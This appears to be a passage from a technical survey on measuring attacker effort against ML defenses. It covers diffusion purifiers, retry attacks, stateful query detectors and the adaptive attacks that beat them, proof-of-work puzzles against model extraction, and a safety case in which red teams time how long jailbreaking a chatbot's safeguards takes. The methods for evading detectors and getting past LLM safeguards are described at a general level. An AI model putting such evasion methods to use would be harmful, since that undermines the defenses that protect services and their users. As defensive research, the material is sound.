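The usual estimate of the work needed to factor a number N with the best known method for ordinary computers is

work = exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

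Leaving out smaller terms, this gives:

| Length of the number | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion |

A common minimum for RSA keys today is 2,048 bits, far beyond what anyone has factored. Cryptographers choose key lengths with this kind of margin because they expect attacks to get easier. A defender who switches from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes decryption take roughly eight times as long and factoring take about a billion times as much work. Such a margin can't protect RSA from a fundamentally better method, such as factoring on a large quantum computer.

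A purifier has no setting that can keep increasing the attacker's computation much faster than the defender's. Adding denoising steps increases both equally, and in the tests so far, adding copies to a vote has increased the defender's computation at least as fast as the attacker's. Adding noise increases only the attacker's computation, but it soon lowers the defender's accuracy too far. Ten extra bits of security would require a thousand times as many random runs, and the noise in the gradient would have to grow about 32-fold to force the attacker to make them. When Li and colleagues raised the initial noise by only half, accuracy on clean pictures fell by 4.5 percentage points.

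A secret might make the attacker's computation grow faster than the defender's, which these settings can't do. Kassis and colleagues suggest purifiers that follow a random process hidden from the attacker, provided the design avoids gradient masking. The 2025 study of malware detection proposes scrambling each input with AES under a secret key before the model reads it, so that attacks built on another model transfer less well. In both cases the defender could replace the secret after a leak. But a longer key wouldn't necessarily make the attack harder, because someone who can query the system can search for a misclassified input without finding the key.

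## Which limits on the attacker a threat model may assume

Any defense looks secure if its designer assumes a weak enough attacker. Suppose a designer claims that DiffPure is safe from anyone who owns only one graphics processor. An attack takes 18 minutes per picture, so one processor can attack 80 pictures a day, and the claim would be false even if attackers had only one. The designer also can't find out what hardware attackers own or stop them from renting more.

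Assuming that an attacker gets only ten login attempts is easier to justify than assuming that the attacker has only one processor, because the login system enforces the limit by blocking the eleventh attempt. The designer merely supposes the limit on processors.

### Limits that a defender can check

A defender can check a limit only if they can observe the activity it restricts. Queries arrive at the defender's server, but attackers calculate gradients on their own machines. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes watching for suspicious series of queries, and notes that this can't work against a white-box attacker, because the defender never sees the attacker's offline computation.

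| Limit | Who can check it | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per account | The service, from its logs | More accounts |
| Accounts per person | The service, through identity checks | Fake or borrowed identities |
| No access to the weights | The service, by auditing its own security | Theft, or training a copy on the model's answers |
| Size of the change to a picture | Nobody who lacks the original picture | A larger change |
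| Computing power | Nobody | Renting more |

The usual 8/255 limit is therefore also assumed, although researchers use it as a definition rather than a claim about real attackers.

An enforced limit can still be weak, as a limit on queries per account hardly matters if new accounts are free. But the defender can test the limit by hiring people to get around it and measuring how long they take. A limit that is supposed rather than enforced may also have good evidence behind it, such as a survey of what phishers do, and that can be enough for deciding what to deploy. However, the defender gets no warning when attackers change their habits.

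### How many times an attacker may try

Researchers disagree most openly about how often an attacker may submit the same picture to a randomized purifier. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* calls the advantage of resubmitting the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs no gradient for this, only the label that comes back each time. If each purification of a picture fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

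chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a picture on which 5 percent of purifications fail, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as successful if any of ten purifications fails. Its main example is logging in, where an attacker needs only one success, and it also mentions laboratories whose face-recognition locks allow five attempts. Under its attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, DiffPure classified images correctly after 42.54 percent of purifications, but only 22.66 percent of images were classified correctly all ten times.

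An attacker can sometimes get an error just by resubmitting an unaltered picture. DiffPure classified unaltered pictures correctly 90.98 percent of the time, but only 76.56 percent of the pictures came through ten purifications without an error. If the errors had been spread evenly over all the pictures, 39 percent would have, so most of the errors fall on a minority of pictures.

An evaluator who purifies each picture once can't distinguish a defense that fails on 5 percent of purifications of every picture from one that always fails on 5 percent of pictures and never on the rest. Both score 95 percent. After ten tries per picture, the first scores 60 percent and the second still scores 95. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of robustness over M tries requires at least M purifications per picture. For example, if an evaluator runs ten purifications of a picture and one fails,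 the estimated chance of surviving five tries is 50 percent, because a random five of the ten include the failure half the time.

Kassis and colleagues object that stopping at ten attempts assumes the system will then block the attacker, and that a spam, phishing or illegal-image filter with no memory of earlier attempts can't do this. They recommend that defenders take a majority vote over many purifications instead.

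Voting helps greatly against an attacker who resubmits a picture until it gets through by luck. If the picture fools 5 percent of purifications, and the mistakes all agree on the same wrong class, a single purification goes wrong once in twenty submissions, but a majority vote over eleven purifications goes wrong only about once in 170,000. The defender does eleven times the work, and the attacker needs more than 8,000 times as many submissions. But if a picture fools 60 percent of purifications in the same way, the vote raises the attacker's chance from 60 to 75 percent. Voting protects only those pictures for which the attacker can't find a change that fools most purifications, and exact gradients are a good way to find one.

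The defender could instead use the same noise every time, so that resubmitting a picture gives the same answer. *Randomness in ML Defenses* tested this on DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 88 percent with fresh noise, 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern and 83 percent when the defense alternated between two. With three patterns, it was as high as with fresh noise. The attack in this test was weaker than later ones, so only the differences between these figures are informative. They suggest that using a single noise pattern removes the risk from retries but makes the first attempt considerably more likely to succeed.

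The two groups are mostly describing different systems. A login page locks the victim's account, so the attacker can't get more tries by opening other accounts. The evaluator should therefore use the number of attempts the page allows. For a filter that doesn't remember earlier attempts, a limit of ten tries is only an assumption. Reporting how often purification fails on each picture would be more useful, since readers could then work out the risk for any number of tries.

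### Recognizing an attack from its queries

When the weights are secret, an attacker can estimate a gradient by submitting many slightly different versions of a picture and comparing the model's outputs. These queries resemble one another far more than an ordinary user's do. Chen and colleagues built a detector that looks for this similarity. It uses a network trained to give similar pictures similar numbers, reduces each picture to 256 numbers, and stores them for each account. If a new query is too close on average to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, the service cancels the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures would trigger a false alarm.

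The natural measure of an attack's difficulty is then the number of accounts the attacker uses up. Two existing attacks always succeeded but triggered averages of 288 and 6,377 detections per adversarial example. The best attack that tried to disguise its queries triggered 97 and succeeded 76 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to avoid detection altogether. At the prices of a commercial image service, one adversarial example would cost about $1,500 in queries, compared with $20 without a detector. Storing the queries would cost the service less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

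The defender's apparent advantage didn't last. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked four detectors of this kind, including the original, with the detectors switched on throughout. An attacker can learn something from each rejection or ban about what the detector treats as similar, and use it to choose later queries.

Blacklight, one of the four, compares each query with those of all users, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rejects suspicious queries instead of banning anyone. Standard attacks never succeeded against it, but on each of three image datasets the best adapted attack succeeded on at least 99 percent of the pictures tested. One attack that typically takes about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier took 1,540 with Blacklight, which adds less than $1 to the attacker's cost.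 The largest increase Feng and colleagues report, on ImageNet, was about $18.

Ordinary attacks spread over several accounts were enough to defeat the original account-banning detector. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong label needed 18 to 21 accounts, and one who would accept any wrong label needed 2 to 14. In 2019, the figure for a particular label was 97. The number of accounts needed fell to about a fifth of that in four years because newer attacks need fewer queries, although the settings differ somewhat.

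Making the detector stricter causes more false alarms. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold, its false-alarm rate went from 0.2 to 0.9 percent, and every attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. A service that receives a million harmless queries a day would reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper bounds on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate. Newer detectors such as *AdvQDet* (2024) still belong to this class and look for queries that are too similar to earlier ones.

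Query detection also does nothing against an attacker who prepares an adversarial picture on another model and submits it once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their defense stops working if the attacker learns the weights.

### Charging users in computation

An attacker without the weights can try to copy the model by submitting many pictures and training another network on the answers. The attacker can then run gradient attacks on the copy offline. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) try to make copying require more computation by having users solve a puzzle before they see each answer.

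The server sends a string of characters, and the user has to find an ending that makes the string's hash begin with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, or about a million for 20 zero bits. The server can check the solution by computing one hash. Each additional zero bit doubles the user's work without changing the server's. Judged only by how the work grows, this would satisfy the middle position, but honest users have to solve the puzzles too.

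Dziedzic and colleagues therefore adjust the difficulty to each user. The service trains a group of models on its own data, 50 of them for CIFAR-10, and has them vote on every query. A query on which they disagree probably reveals more about the training data. The puzzles get harder as a user's total drifts away from what an ordinary user's would be. On CIFAR-10, the time to get all the answers changed as follows:

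| User | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| Copying with ordinary-looking pictures | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| Copying with pictures from another dataset | 9,000 | 148 s | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Copying with pictures from another dataset | 30,000 | 494 s | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Copying with generated pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

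The attacker who made the best copy had to do almost no extra computation, because their queries looked like anyone else's. The puzzles mainly burden attackers who can't get suitable pictures, and even they would pay only modest sums. At $1 an hour for a processor, the 24 hours cost $24, and the extra 30 days in the last row cost about $730.

An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts, each with a short, harmless-looking history. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest preventing this by setting the puzzle difficulty separately for each query, but they leave that to future work. They tested the puzzles only against attempts to copy the model, so the effect on attackers who query it directly to find adversarial examples is unknown.

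Proof of work gives the defender evidence of computation on someone else's machine that the defender couldn't otherwise observe. But a solved puzzle shows only that the user did at least a certain amount of computation, and can't show that an attacker is unable to do more.

### Effort as a measure for deployed language models

The developer of a chatbot runs the model on its own servers, sees the requests, controls the accounts and can change the safeguards at any time. In this setting, the time an attacker needs is an accepted measure of security. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use this measure. A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help an inexperienced person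 cause large-scale harm. It follows a five-step procedure from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate classifiers on requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans repeat offenders. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and it updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

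To measure how well this works, the developer hires a red team, skilled people who try to get past the safeguards. Experts write harmful requests that represent what a real attacker would need. The developer records how many of these requests each team member has got the model to answer usefully after a given time. Banning team members would slow the test down, so the developer tells them when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use.

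Clymer and colleagues turn these times into an estimate of risk. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and would make five a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. If the red team's results imply 40 days of extra work to get past the safeguards, the same project takes 60. The developer then needs to know how long people would persist. If 50 percent of those who start would continue for 20 days but only 10 percent for 60, the safeguards stop four out of five of the attackers who would otherwise have finished. The full model uses smooth curves instead of single numbers:

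expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The developer calculates this with and without the AI model available, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

This calculation mixes enforced and assumed limits. The developer enforces the bans and updates, and measures the delay they cause. The estimate of the attacker's persistence comes from a survey of experts, and the threat model covers only "novices", who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. That budget limit would not protect a purifier, because at $1 an hour and 18 minutes per picture, $30,000 pays for exact-gradient attacks on 100,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

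In the safety case, the red team keeps working after the launch so that the developer can update the first risk estimate. The team may search the internet for new jailbreaks or buy them, as a real attacker might. If the estimated risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone published a jailbreak that worked on every request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month deadline was short enough. They call the deadline arbitrary and say it would be too long if an attacker could cause the harm within days.

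Effort means more here than it does for a purifier because failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. A blocked request counts against the account, and an update may disable a method that had worked. Someone attacking a purifier with public weights can fail a thousand times in private and submit only the picture that works. The red team's hours also include the human ingenuity needed to devise attacks.

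The measure has weaknesses. Once one person publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work, so how quickly the developer responds may matter more than the effort of finding it. The red team also has to be at least as capable and motivated as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having none.

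### When the weights are public

Almost all of these limits disappear when a developer releases a model's weights. Users who run the model themselves have no account to lose, and nobody sees their requests. They can leave out the separate classifiers and keep the old version when the developer publishes a safer one. The training to refuse harmful requests remains, but an attacker can test it in private for as long as they like. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured computation on downloadable models, so their counts measure only this remaining obstacle. Clymer and colleagues restrict their safety case to models that the developer hosts, and leave aside other arguments for releasing a model, such as that it could make society more resilient to misuse.

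Research on purifiers nearly always assumes the weights are public, so the only resource left to limit is the attacker's computing power, which the defender can't check. A company could keep its purifier secret, limit queries and ban suspicious users. A threat model could legitimately assume those limits, but they would also protect a classifier without a purifier, so that protection shouldn't be attributed to the purifier.
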